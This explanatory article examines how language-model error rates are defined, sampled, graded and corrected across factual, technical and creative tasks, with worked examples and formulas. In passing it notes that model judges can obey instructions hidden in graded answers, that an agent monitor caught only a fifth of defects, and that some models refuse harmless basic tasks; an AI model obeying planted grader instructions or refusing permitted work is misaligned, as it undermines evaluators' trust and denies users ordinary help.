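# Where language models err: error rates on factual, specialised, technical and creative tasks

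## What counts as an error, and what kinds of task are compared

A large language model is a computer program that responds to text with text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each run on one. People use them to look up facts, write software, draft documents and get a second opinion, and some of the replies are wrong. A common view is that language models make few mistakes on simple factual questions, more on specialised, technical and creative work, and the most on design decisions in programming and subjective analysis.

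That view combines at least four claims. Errors might rise because the subject is rare, because the task is technically difficult, because the request has many requirements, or because the task is open-ended and leaves room for invention. These features don't always occur together. For example, the year in which a minor medieval bishop died is a rare fact but not a technical one, and writing a birthday poem is a very open-ended task that most people would call easy.

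### How a model produces an answer

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In the first, the model predicts the next word, or fragment of a word, across an enormous body of text, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to improve the predictions. *ChatGPT* (Kocoń, Cichecki and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-3, the model from which ChatGPT descends, on 45 terabytes of text and that it has 175 billion parameters.

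The second stage uses human feedback. OpenAI recruited 40 annotators, who wrote sample answers and ranked different answers to the same prompt. A second model learned to predict those rankings, and OpenAI used its scores to train the first model further. Developers now also train models on results that a computer can check, such as whether code passes its tests.

A trained language model answers a prompt by computing a probability for every possible next fragment of text, picking one, adding it and repeating until the answer is complete. This process does not check whether the answer is true, though many products now let the model search the web or run code while answering.

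### What counts as an error

An error rate is the share of graded responses that fail a stated standard. A figure such as "20% errors" means very little unless the reader knows the standard and which responses were graded.

What counts as an error depends on a standard set outside the model. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a mathematical analysis, splits the set 𝒳 of all plausible strings of text into errors and valid strings, 𝒳 = ℰ ∪ 𝒱, where ℰ can be any subset. Somebody has to decide what belongs in ℰ before errors can be counted. One choice is hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements that the model presents as fact. In the paper's example, none of three popular models gave the right title or year when asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Under another choice of ℰ, a three-page reply to a user who wanted one line is an error even if every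 sentence in it is true.

A less obvious problem is deciding which attempts to include in the denominator of an error rate. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, and its questions are basic. It separates wrong answers from responses blocked by the provider's filter, responses that hit the length limit before reaching an answer, and failures of the test software. It counts only wrong answers as model errors, but its main score also treats refusals as failures, on the grounds that models should not refuse harmless basic tasks. These distinctions matter for some models. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, hit the length limit on only 2.0% of its attempts, but those attempts affected 14.7% of the question families.

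Abstention, or declining to answer or replying "I don't know", raises the same problem. If a grader keeps abstentions in the denominator without counting them as errors, a model that rarely answers looks accurate. If the grader drops them, the rate covers only the questions the model attempted. *EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, may have the tidiest accounting in this literature. One Word-processing run out of 240 tasks had contradictory records, so the denominator for that configuration is 239. Its quality figures cover only the violations its rules catch, since a skipped check adds nothing to the count.

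A response can fail in four ways. It can state something false, miss a requirement in the prompt, or deliver something that does not work, such as a program that crashes or a file that will not open. A competent judge can also find a response poor even if it has none of these faults.

An older study of programming questions shows how far these come apart. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, took 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another, put them to the free version of ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5) and labelled the answers by hand:

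- 52% contained incorrect information. Among those incorrect answers, 28% had faulty code.
- 35% left part of the question unaddressed or gave no complete solution.
- 77% contained redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary material.

So the same set of answers has an error rate of 35%, 52% or 77%, depending on what counts as an error. Kabir and colleagues also found that 78% of the answers differed in some way from the ones the site's users had accepted. They were right not to call that an error rate, because almost half of the correct answers to debugging questions fixed the problem in a different way from the human answer. A grader who had only the human answer for comparison might have marked them wrong.

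One kind of failure does not reliably indicate another. The test data described in *Autorubric* (2026), a system for grading with language models, include answers that are factually wrong but naturally written, and others that are correct but robotic, so a grader cannot rely on one overall impression.

### Four prompts about a library

Suppose that a town library is replacing its lending software, and a librarian puts four prompts to a language model:

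1. What does ISBN stand for?
2. In SIP2, the protocol that connects self-checkout machines to library software, which message number requests a loan?
3. Design the database tables for three branches that hold several copies of a title, lend them and take reservations.
4. We fine borrowers 20 cents a day and block any card that owes more than $10, including children's cards. Is that fair?

| Prompt | False statement | Unmet requirement | Does not work | Judged poor |
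|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISBN | "International Serial Book Number" | – | – | – |
| SIP2 | Gives 09, which reports a return, where the answer is 11 | – | – | – |
| Database | Claims that the tables prevent two simultaneous loans of one copy, when they do not | Has no place for reservations | The script refers to a table that it never creates | Repeats the author's name on every copy, so that one correction takes dozens of edits |
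| Fairness | Cites a study that does not exist | Ignores the children's cards | Only if the librarian also wants something to use, such as a new scale of fines | Offers generic pros and cons that would fit any fine |

The ISBN question is a simple factual prompt, meaning a short question with one widely documented answer. Most responses to it are either correct or false, though a response can also fail in other ways, such as by burying the answer under five paragraphs.

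The SIP2 question also has one answer. It is a specialised task because it needs knowledge held mainly by people trained in a field, and a librarian without that training would have no reason to doubt "09". Experts often have to define what counts as an error in such work. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), which deals with questions about scholarly literature, lists misattributed or fabricated citations, faulty syntheses of several papers, and subtle misstatements of chronology or method, all of which a lay reader could easily miss.

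The database prompt is an open-ended task, one with many acceptable responses and no single reference answer to grade against. It involves many design decisions, which are programming choices that the request leaves open, such as how to structure data or divide a program into parts. For example, the system could give each loan its own row in a table, or just attach the current borrower's name to the copy. The second option is simpler but keeps no record of who had the book before, which is a defect for one library and an advantage for another that wants to protect its readers' privacy. Part of the prompt is still a verifiable task, a task whose result can be checked easily and reliably, for example by running tests. The script either builds the tables or stops with an error message. But a test that takes a minute to run can't show whether the structure will serve the library in five years.

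The fairness prompt calls for subjective analysis, which means interpreting or evaluating something on which competent people can reasonably disagree. A conclusion is not an error just because a reader rejects it, but citing an invented study is an error whatever the reader's view.

A creative commission can fail in as many ways as the database. If the library wanted an animated advertisement, the result could give the wrong opening hours, run far too short, fail to play or look amateurish. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports most of these kinds of failure. It tested AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out longer tasks, on 240 freelance projects ranging from architecture to game development. Human evaluators compared the results with professionals' work and found poor quality in 45.6% of the deliverables, missing or malformed parts in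 35.7%, corrupted or unusable files in 17.6% and inconsistencies between files in 14.8%. Some deliverables had more than one of these problems. The failures included an eight-second video where the client had wanted eight minutes, and web games that worked but had graphics below professional standards.

Mazeika and colleagues abandoned itemised checklists because a design could satisfy every item and still be unacceptable to a client. They also ruled out a model judge, a language model that grades language model responses, as not yet capable enough. In autumn 2025, the best agent matched or beat the human professional on 2.5% of projects. These were mostly creative projects, such as logos and sound effects for a retro video game.

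### Taking the claim apart

The ISBN and SIP2 questions differ mainly in rarity. The database prompt is more technical than the ISBN question, has more requirements and has no single correct answer. If a model fails more often on the database prompt, the comparison cannot show which of these differences was responsible.

"Specificity" can also be ambiguous, because a prompt can narrow what counts as a good response either through rare subject matter or through many stated requirements. The SIP2 question is specific because its subject is rare, while the database prompt would become specific if the librarian added ten conditions. These two kinds of specificity may not affect the error rate in the same way. Each added condition is another requirement the model can miss, but it also leaves the model less to guess. *Why you shouldn't fully trust ChatGPT* (2025), a survey of published error rates,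 reports that structured prompts with plenty of context can lower error rates, and that vague or very open ones often raise them.

Rarity and difficulty do seem separable in practice. *KLEAR* (2026), an evaluation of language models in Korean, sorts 5,808 wrong responses by cause. In 3,422 of them (59%), the model lacked the necessary knowledge or recalled it incorrectly. In 1,736 (30%), the knowledge was available but the model applied it badly to the case at hand. Nearly all the rest were invalid outputs or defective questions. These figures are shares of the errors, so they don't show how often a model makes either kind. They do suggest that a reference book would help with errors of knowledge but do little for errors of application.

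The Stack Overflow answers also suggest that models err more on rarer subjects. GPT-3.5 gave incorrect information on 45% of the most-viewed questions, 54% of those with average views and 58% of the least-viewed, a statistically significant relation. Error rates did not differ significantly by type of question, at 55% for debugging, 53% for how-to and 52% for conceptual questions. View counts only roughly indicate how much training text covers a subject, but the result still fits poorly with the common view that errors depend on the type of work.

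### Early findings about old models

The best-known early evidence for uneven error rates concerns GPT-3.5 and the first versions of GPT-4, which are several generations older than the models of late 2026. It matters mainly for the conclusions people drew from it.

In February 2023 Kocoń and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 25 language analysis tasks, most of them subjective even for people, such as recognising emotion or offensiveness. ChatGPT's results were on average about 25% worse than those of the best existing systems, and the gap grew with the difficulty of the task, especially for emotion recognition. The team had expected weakness on subjective tasks, partly because OpenAI had picked annotators who agreed closely with one another. The "right" emotion in such a dataset is whatever an earlier group of readers felt, and Kocoń and colleagues doubt that a universal truth exists there, so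 some unknown part of the shortfall is disagreement with those readers. The 25% is also a comparison with other systems, not an error rate.

The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from an experiment with 758 Boston Consulting Group staff, first circulated as a working paper in September 2023. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, gave some of the consultants GPT-4, gave others GPT-4 with a short course on prompting, and left a control group without AI. About half the participants developed a new shoe through 18 tasks, including brainstorming, market analysis and a press release. Graders scored their work on a ten-point scale, with averages of 4.38 without AI, 5.68 with GPT-4 and 5.86 with GPT-4 and the course. The other half had to say which of a company's brands had the most growth potential. The control group was right 84.5% of the time,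 the GPT-4 group 70.6% and the group with the course 60%.

The brand case does not prove that AI fails at complex analysis, though people sometimes cite it as proof. The researchers designed it so that GPT-4 would struggle, with a spreadsheet that looked complete and a detail in the interview notes that overturned its message. This is a deliberate selection effect, a distortion that arises because the tasks observed are not a random sample of all tasks. The figures also describe people working with a model, and Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us* (2026) attributes the wrong answers to consultants who trusted its analysis too much. GPT-4 helped with the open-ended, inventive work and did harm on a problem with one right answer, which is contrary to the common view, at least about creative work.

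The experiment also showed that a recommendation can be more coherent without being correct. Graders who did not know the solution scored each recommendation for coherence. Among consultants who got the case wrong, those with GPT-4 scored about one and a half points higher than those without.

*Why you shouldn't fully trust ChatGPT* tried to compare whole fields, using results for models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. It reports error rates of 8% to 83% in healthcare and 20% to 30% in engineering. In business and economics, the rate fell from about 50% with GPT-3.5 to 15% to 20% with GPT-4. Within software work, the requirements and design phases have the lowest error rates, about 5% to 20%, compared with 10% to 50% for coding, testing and maintenance. Taken at face value, these figures contradict the idea that models err most in design decisions.

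The survey's error rates are hard to compare because the underlying studies counted different things: some counted false statements, some unfinished tasks, and some answers that users rejected. In certain cases, a common rate had to be inferred. A low figure for design may only mean that design studies used a more lenient standard. The survey's sourcing is also weak. It was written with ChatGPT's assistance and bases its categories of error partly on *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, which it credits to "S. Bang". The paper with that title (2021) is by other people, is about how to train models, and appeared a year before ChatGPT existed.

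## How error rates on unlike tasks are measured and compared

To compare error rates on two kinds of task, a researcher samples prompts, labels them by type, collects a model's responses, grades them, and computes an error rate for each type with a margin of uncertainty. Each step can create a gap between the two rates even if the model errs equally often on both types.

### Sampling the prompts

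A model's error rate depends on the mix of prompts used to test it. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) report that Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, answered 62% of about 3,800 natural-science questions correctly. Adding 500 copies of each of the 699 hardest questions would lower the same model's accuracy to below 40%.

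*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult chatbot requests. The researchers started with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and removed duplicates, longer conversations and anything not in English. They sorted the rest into 4,000 topics and had GPT-4-Turbo score each prompt from 0 to 7. They discarded prompts scoring below 6 and topics averaging below 5, then took two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics. The topics of game development and mathematical proofs scored high, and "Flirty Texting Strategies" scored low.

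This filtering is a sensible way to tell strong models from weak ones, but the failure rate on those 500 prompts is not the failure rate on ordinary technical requests. Zhou and colleagues also filtered, admitting only benchmarks on which models of GPT-4's level scored under 75%. If a researcher compares everyday factual questions with a set of programming tasks with the easy ones removed, the filtering alone will make programming look more error-prone. Records of real use are also selective, because people choose which tasks to bring to a chatbot.

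The format of the questions also affects the error rate. A model that cannot answer 20% of the questions and guesses at random on those will get 15% wrong on a test with four options per question, 18% with ten options, and close to 20% if it has to write the answer itself.

### Labelling the prompts

Li and colleagues' score is the number of these seven criteria that a prompt meets:

- specificity: it asks for a well-defined output and leaves no ambiguity
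- domain knowledge: it tests understanding of a particular field
- complexity: it has several components, variables or levels
- problem-solving: it requires analysing a problem and working out a solution
- creativity: it needs a creative approach
- technical accuracy: the answer has to be precise and technically correct
- real-world application: it relates to practical use

"Specificity" here is the kind that comes from stated requirements. Rare subject matter would fall under domain knowledge.

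A researcher could test the common view by comparing error rates on prompts that differ in only one of these criteria. Li and colleagues used the criteria to select prompts, adding up the points for each one. A prompt with a score of 6 might lack creativity or technical accuracy, and the total doesn't show which. They found that higher scores widened the gap in performance between stronger and weaker models, but this doesn't show how often the stronger model was wrong.

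Labels can also be mistaken. On 200 prompts, GPT-4-Turbo's labels matched the majority vote of three other models 85.6% of the time, but the check used no human labels. Random mislabelling makes a real gap look smaller. If the true error rates are 5% on factual prompts and 25% on creative ones, and 15% of the prompts under each label belong under the other, the measured rates will be 8% and 22%. Mislabelling can also create a false gap, for example if the labeller tends to mistake long prompts for creative ones.

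Zhou and colleagues instead rated how much of each ability a question demands, using 18 scales. Eleven cover general capabilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two are atypicality (how unlikely it is that the question has appeared in books or online) and volume (how long a competent person would need). Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or more", and each step up is supposed to mean that about a tenth as many people could answer, from roughly one person in 100 at level 3 to one in 10,000 at level 5. A separate measure, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong.

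GPT-4o assigned the levels for 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample of 900 ratings, its agreement with a consensus of human raters averaged 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. The team then tested 15 models, whose scores ranged from 10% of questions correct for Babbage-002 to 84% for OpenAI's o1.

For each model they trained a simple statistical predictor that used a question's demand levels to estimate the probability that the model would answer it correctly. They scored the predictor by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen question the model got right above a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Averaged over the models, with more weight on the more accurate ones, the AUROC was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary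 for general readers, gives about 88% "accuracy" on new tasks. That figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which is a different measure from accuracy on new ones.

In the supplement to the version of their paper that *Nature* published in 2026, Zhou and colleagues tried to predict success from the type of work, using six categories such as summarisation, technical assistance and information retrieval. The AUROC was only 0.66 on familiar tasks and 0.56 on new benchmarks, which is barely better than guessing. A single rating of overall difficulty did better, at 0.73 on familiar tasks. Atypicality, volume and unguessability together reached 0.74, without any information about the subject or the skills involved. At least for these questions, knowing what kind of work a prompt asks for helps little in predicting whether the model will fail.

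The choice of questions limits these findings, though. To keep grading reliable, Zhou and colleagues left out tasks with several valid answers or long responses, which excludes nearly all creative work, design decisions and subjective analysis. The scales could in principle describe such tasks, but error rates for them can't be inferred from this study. The newest models tested date from January 2025.

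### Collecting the responses

Using identical settings for two tasks does not guarantee a fair comparison, because a limit on response length that never affects a one-line fact may cut off a database design halfway through. Zhou and colleagues allowed most models 2,000 tokens (fragments of text) per response, but allowed 16,384 for models that write out long reasoning before they answer.

The number of tries matters even more. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, sometimes even at the setting that is meant to remove randomness. Consider a model that has an 80% chance of success on every try, and give it five independent tries at each prompt:

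| What counts as success | Error rate |
|---|---|
| The response to a single try is right | 20% |
| At least one of five responses is right | 0.03% |
| All five responses are right | 67% |

The middle rule suits a programmer who can run five candidate programs and keep the one that works. The last rule matters to someone who relies on a chatbot for drug doses and cannot spot a bad answer. Error rates are not comparable if a programming benchmark allows several attempts per question and a factual benchmark allows only one.

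The arithmetic holds only if the tries are independent, and often they aren't. Another model might fail on the same fifth of the prompts every time, and its error rate would then be 20% under all three rules. Repeated tries therefore help to distinguish a model that lacks some piece of knowledge from one that has it but answers inconsistently.

The error rate also rises with the number of parts of a response that must all be right. Zhou and colleagues give the example of ten simple additions in one exercise, with credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each sum right 98% of the time, independently, will fail the exercise 18% of the time, although the arithmetic is no harder. A request with ten stated requirements likewise has a higher error rate than a request with one. That rate matters to a user who needs all ten, but it does not show that the model handles any one requirement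 worse. To test that, a study would also have to report the error rate per requirement.

### Ways of grading

For questions with an exact answer, the grader compares the response with a reference. This takes little work and suits the ISBN question from the library example, but a strict text match would reject "It stands for International Standard Book Number" if the reference contained only the last four words. Many benchmarks now use a language model to decide whether the response and the reference mean the same thing. An outdated or mistaken reference can lead the grader to reject correct responses and accept wrong ones.

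In a program test, the grader runs the code and checks the results. For the library's database, a test might lend out a copy and then check that the system refuses to lend it again. Tests miss whatever their writer didn't think of, such as reservations. They also fail good work if they depend on something the prompt never mentioned. For example, a test that looks for a table called "loans" will reject a sound design that names the table "lending".

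**Expert rubric.** An expert writes down in advance what a good response must contain, and graders check each item. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading open-text legal answers, concludes that a task-specific rubric improves agreement between automatic and human graders more than anything else does. A rubric also lets students challenge a grade by disputing a single criterion. But a rubric produces a score, so someone has to choose the pass mark below which a response counts as an error. Setting that mark at 60% on one task and 100% on another would by itself create a gap in error rates.

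In **pairwise preference** grading, the grader sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Arena-Hard compares each model with a fixed baseline, originally an early GPT-4, on a five-point scale. Judges can favour whichever response comes first, so Arena-Hard runs each comparison twice, swapping the order the second time, for a total of 1,000 judgments on 500 prompts.

Losing a comparison doesn't mean a response contains an error, because both responses may be correct or both wrong. The loss rate also changes with the baseline. Under Arena-Hard's default instructions, reproduced in *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), the judge writes its own answer first, then weighs correctness, creativity "when needed" and missing information in a single verdict. Li and colleagues report a 98.6% correlation with human preference rankings, which supports using the benchmark to rank models.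 But a ranking can be right even if the judge grades one kind of task much more harshly than another.

**Model judge.** A language model can do any of these jobs except running the program tests. *SoK* lists some known faults: the model's verdicts vary between runs, it favours long answers, and it can follow instructions hidden in the answer it is judging. The preference for length can create false differences in error rates between tasks, since a story or a design document has far more room for padding than a date.

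### Scoring abstentions

A model may abstain on a factual question but rarely does so when someone asks for a poem, so the rule for scoring abstentions affects the two sides of a comparison unequally. Take 100 factual prompts with 60 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 30 abstentions, and 100 creative prompts with 80 acceptable responses, 15 failures and 5 refusals:

| Rule | Factual | Creative |
|---|---|---|
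| Wrong answers out of all prompts | 10% | 15% |
| Wrong answers out of attempted prompts | 14.3% | 15.8% |
| Everything except a right answer, out of all prompts | 40% | 20% |

Factual work looks safer under the top rule and twice as risky under the bottom one. Which rule is appropriate depends on how much an abstention matters to the user. For somebody who can look the answer up elsewhere, "I don't know" is much better than a confident mistake, while a company that wants to automate a task may count both as failures. Some tests penalise wrong answers more than abstentions. If a right answer earns one point, an abstention zero and a wrong answer minus three, attempting a question raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds 75%. Such a scheme combines the three outcomes into one score, so a study that uses it should still publish the count of each.

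On open-ended tasks, a model can ask a clarifying question, which is similar to abstaining. Under Arena-Hard's instructions, asking for more information is better than answering on assumptions when a prompt is ambiguous. Program tests would fail the same reply because it contains no code to run.

### How well model judges agree with experts

Model graders agree with humans most often when there is a reference answer. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet grade responses against a reference answer, and a manual check of 100 gradings found 98 correct. They had already discarded about 12% of the questions because the two graders did not clearly agree, so the figure applies to questions that are easy to grade. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a model grader with human raters on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions that had official answers.

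Rubrics extend this to longer responses. *BLUEX v2* (2026) uses open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, and two reviewers and a judge each marked the same 200 rubric items as met or unmet. In *LexRubric* (2026), three legal experts and a judge applied expert rubrics to open-ended legal work by six models. Without a reference or rubric, evaluation depends on taste and foresight. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), human annotators and model judges chose which of two research proposals was more original and which would have more impact.

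| What the judge graded | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|
| Questions with a reference answer (Zhou and colleagues) | 98% |
| Legal questions with an official answer (*Beyond Case Law*) | 88.3% |
| Exam answers, item by item (*BLUEX v2*) | 87.0% and 89.5% |
| Open-ended legal work, item by item (*LexRubric*) | 79.4% |
| Impact of research proposals (*Night Science*) | 76.7% |
| Originality of research proposals (*Night Science*) | 72.4% |

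The rows fall in the expected order, but the differences between them are imprecise. Each study used its own judge and human graders, and each proposal figure comes from only about 60 comparisons, so 76.7% could easily be 65% or 86%. Raw agreement also includes agreement by chance, since two graders tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. In the Brazilian exams, kappa was 0.64 and 0.69 for the judge, compared with 0.82 between the two human reviewers. In *LexRubric*, it was 0.59.

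Model judges do far worse on creative writing. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared human and model ratings of human-written stories on 11 subjective qualities. Only elaboration had a rank correlation above 0.30, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For surprise the correlation was 0.01, so the model's ratings gave almost no indication of which stories people found surprising. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025), a judge identified only three of the 150 creative texts in a set of 300.

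The studies collected in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) show that experts often disagree with one another about stories and arguments, so a judge can't agree with all of them. But expert disagreement doesn't explain every failure. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts agreed with each other at a rate of 0.861 on the overall usefulness of literature reviews. Two model judges agreed with each other above 0.7 on every quality, including those on which they agreed poorly with the experts, probably because both favour fluent, well-formatted text. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that either is right, which also weakens the checks that Li and colleagues made on their labels.

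*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) found that 26 model judges grading Thai bar-exam essays converged on the reading most human examiners favoured and missed the minority reading. Such a judge would be stable and usually match the panel's majority, but it would mark down responses that a competent examiner would have accepted. These responses are most common in subjective analysis.

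Replacing the model judge with a non-expert human does not solve the problem. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared crowd workers' ratings of summaries with those of experts, using a coefficient on which 0 again means chance agreement. The crowd's agreement with the experts was 0.02 on coherence, 0.06 on relevance, and negative on consistency and fluency. Two model judges agreed with the experts more than the crowd did on every criterion except fluency. On fluency, both models also had negative agreement, and one was barely better than the crowd.

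### What grading mistakes do to an error rate

A grader can make two kinds of mistake. The false-alarm rate *a* is the share of acceptable responses that it marks as errors, and the miss rate *m* is the share of real errors that it lets through. If the true error rate is *e*, the grader catches e(1 − m) of all responses as real errors and wrongly flags (1 − e)a of them. The reported rate is the sum:

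observed = e(1 − m) + (1 − e)a

Suppose a model has a true error rate of 10% on both factual and creative prompts, with 1,000 responses to each. The factual grader misses 10% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of good responses. It therefore catches 90 of the 100 errors and flags 45 of the 900 good responses, giving a measured error rate of 13.5%. The creative grader misses 30% of errors and wrongly flags 25% of good responses. It catches 70 errors and flags 225 good responses, giving a measured rate of 29.5%. The difference between the graders alone makes the model's error rate appear more than twice as high on creative prompts.

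Grading errors can also hide a real difference between tasks. Suppose the true error rate for creative work is 30%, and a lenient grader wrongly flags 2% of sound outputs (a = 2%) and misses 60% of errors (m = 60%). The measured rate is then 13.4%, almost the same as the factual grader gives for a true rate of 10%.

In practice, graders can be too strict or too lenient. In *Beyond Case Law*, the human raters found 28.0% of the answers wrong, while the judge marked 37.9% wrong. The judge's miss rate was only 3.2%, but its false-alarm rate was 15%, partly because it rejected correct answers that it rated as not detailed enough. The judge in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* was far stricter. If "not creative" counts as an error, its false-alarm rate was 98%, and it reported an error rate of 99% when the true rate was 50%. The judge in *BLUEX v2* was too lenient.

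*Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions and found only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. In the paper's hypothetical example, a judge with a miss rate near 80% reports an error rate of 10%, and the true rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%. A reported rate of zero from such a judge gives almost no information about the true rate.

The formula can also be written as observed = a + e(1 − a − m). If *a* and *m* are the same for both tasks, subtracting one observed rate from the other cancels the false-alarm term *a* and multiplies the true gap by 1 − a − m. With the creative grader above, this factor is 0.45, so a true gap of 20 points would appear as 9, still with the right sign. Even if one model judge grades everything, its values of *a* and *m* may be quite different on facts and on stories.

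*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) works out when a grader's mistakes bias results upward and when they bias them downward. In terms of error rates, a grader overstates the true rate when that rate is below a/(a + m) and understates it when the rate is above, where a is the share of good responses the grader flags by mistake and m is the share of errors it misses. For the creative grader that point is 45%. Overstatement is a particular problem for the best models, because they produce few errors for the grader to miss and many good responses for it to flag by mistake.

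### Correcting the rate and stating the uncertainty

If *a* and *m* are known, solving the formula for *e* recovers the true rate:

e = (observed − a) / (1 − a − m)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after a 1978 paper on screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges. For the creative grader, it gives (0.295 − 0.25)/0.45, or 10%, which is the correct value.

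Researchers have to estimate *a* and *m* from a calibration set, a sample of responses that both humans and the judge have graded. Small mistakes in these estimates can have large effects. If the estimate of *a* is three points too high or too low, the corrected creative rate comes out at 3.6% or 15.6%. The same mistake moves the factual rate only to 6.7% or 13.1%. Tasks with less accurate judges need the correction more, but it is also less dependable for them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) likewise warns that the correction becomes unstable as the judge gets closer to guessing, because the denominator approaches zero.

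Lee and colleagues calculate how much human grading this takes. In one of their examples, with a = 10% and m = 30%, narrowing the confidence interval to less than ten points takes about 200 hand-graded responses, even if the judge grades an unlimited number. They recommend a pilot of about ten good and ten bad responses to find out which kind of mistake adds more to the uncertainty, then focusing the remaining effort on that kind.

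Comparisons are also uncertain because each error rate comes from a limited number of prompts. If a model makes 10 errors on 100 factual prompts and 20 on 100 creative prompts, the gap is 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0 to 20. Collecting five responses to each of 100 prompts gives less precision than testing 500 different prompts, because responses to the same prompt tend to fail together. A study that compares every pair of ten task types makes 45 comparisons, and about two of them would look statistically significant at the usual 5% level even if all ten types had the same error rate.

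All of these corrections treat human grades as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that the graders agree or that a fixed rule settles their disputes. That assumption is harmless when grading responses about the meaning of ISBN, but two competent panels grading responses about the library's fines could produce different values of *e*, and a larger calibration set would not remove the difference.

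## Theory: why some tasks should produce more errors

Even a perfect grader would probably find more errors on some tasks than on others. The main reasons are that the facts may be rare, the model may have to get many things right at once, training may have given it little reliable feedback on that kind of work, and the user may have left out something the answer depends on. However, errors may be less likely on open-ended tasks, because they accept many different answers.

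### Rare facts

The main theorem about rarity concerns base models, which have had only the first stage of training. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revises the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The argument relates writing a valid statement to recognising one.

Imagine a quiz in which half the statements are valid ones from the kind of text the model trained on, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this quiz. Count it as accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|ℰ|, where |ℰ| is the number of possible errors. Its quiz result then sets a minimum for the error rate of what it writes:

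err ≥ 2 × err_quiz − |𝒱|/|ℰ| − δ

Here |𝒱| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. For a language model, δ is the gap between the total probability it assigns to the statements it accepts and the share of real text that those statements make up. The first stage of training tends to keep δ small, because a large gap could be reduced by simply scaling those probabilities up or down, which would improve the model's predictions.

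The factor of 2 comes from the errors that the model accepts, since each makes up only 1/(2|ℰ|) of the quiz but more than 1/|ℰ| of what the model writes. Valid statements that the model rejects also lead to errors, but indirectly. A calibrated model gives the rejected group about as much total probability as real text does. No single statement in that group gets more than 1/|ℰ|, so the valid ones can receive at most |𝒱|/|ℰ| between them, and the rest of the group's probability goes to errors.

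Spelling has patterns, so a model can do well on a quiz about it. Birthdays have none. If the training text never gave somebody's birthday, no amount of skill will separate the right date from the 364 wrong ones. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues prove a second result, which holds with at least 99% probability:

err ≥ s − 2/|ℰ_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that state a fact found nowhere else in the training data, and |ℰ_c| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any prompt (364 for birthdays). The error rate covers all prompts, and "I don't know" counts as a valid answer.

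Suppose a model trains on 10,000 statements of birthdays, and 2,000 of them concern people who appear only once. Then s, the share of statements about such people, is 20%. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of further prompts of the same kind will concern people who were absent from the training data. The model learned from text that gives dates, so it answers these prompts with a date, which is nearly always wrong. A calibrated base model will therefore have an error rate of about 20%. The 2,000 statements serve only to estimate how much is missing from the training data, and the model may well get those birthdays right.

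The formula doesn't guarantee a 20% error rate for a sample of N = 10,000, because the square-root term is 0.90, which makes the minimum negative. With 100 million examples, 20 million of them one-offs, the term shrinks to 0.015 and the guaranteed minimum is 18% if δ is zero. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model could keep its error rate to about 20.1% in that case, so the rule of thumb is close to exact for large samples.

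*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) tested the relation on models simple enough to control completely. These models generated each item in a film record (actor, co-star, title, director, genre, year) based only on the item before it. As the share of one-off records rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records in the models' output rose from about 0% to about 50%. The increase is half what the formula would give with δ at zero, which makes sense because miscalibration also rose.

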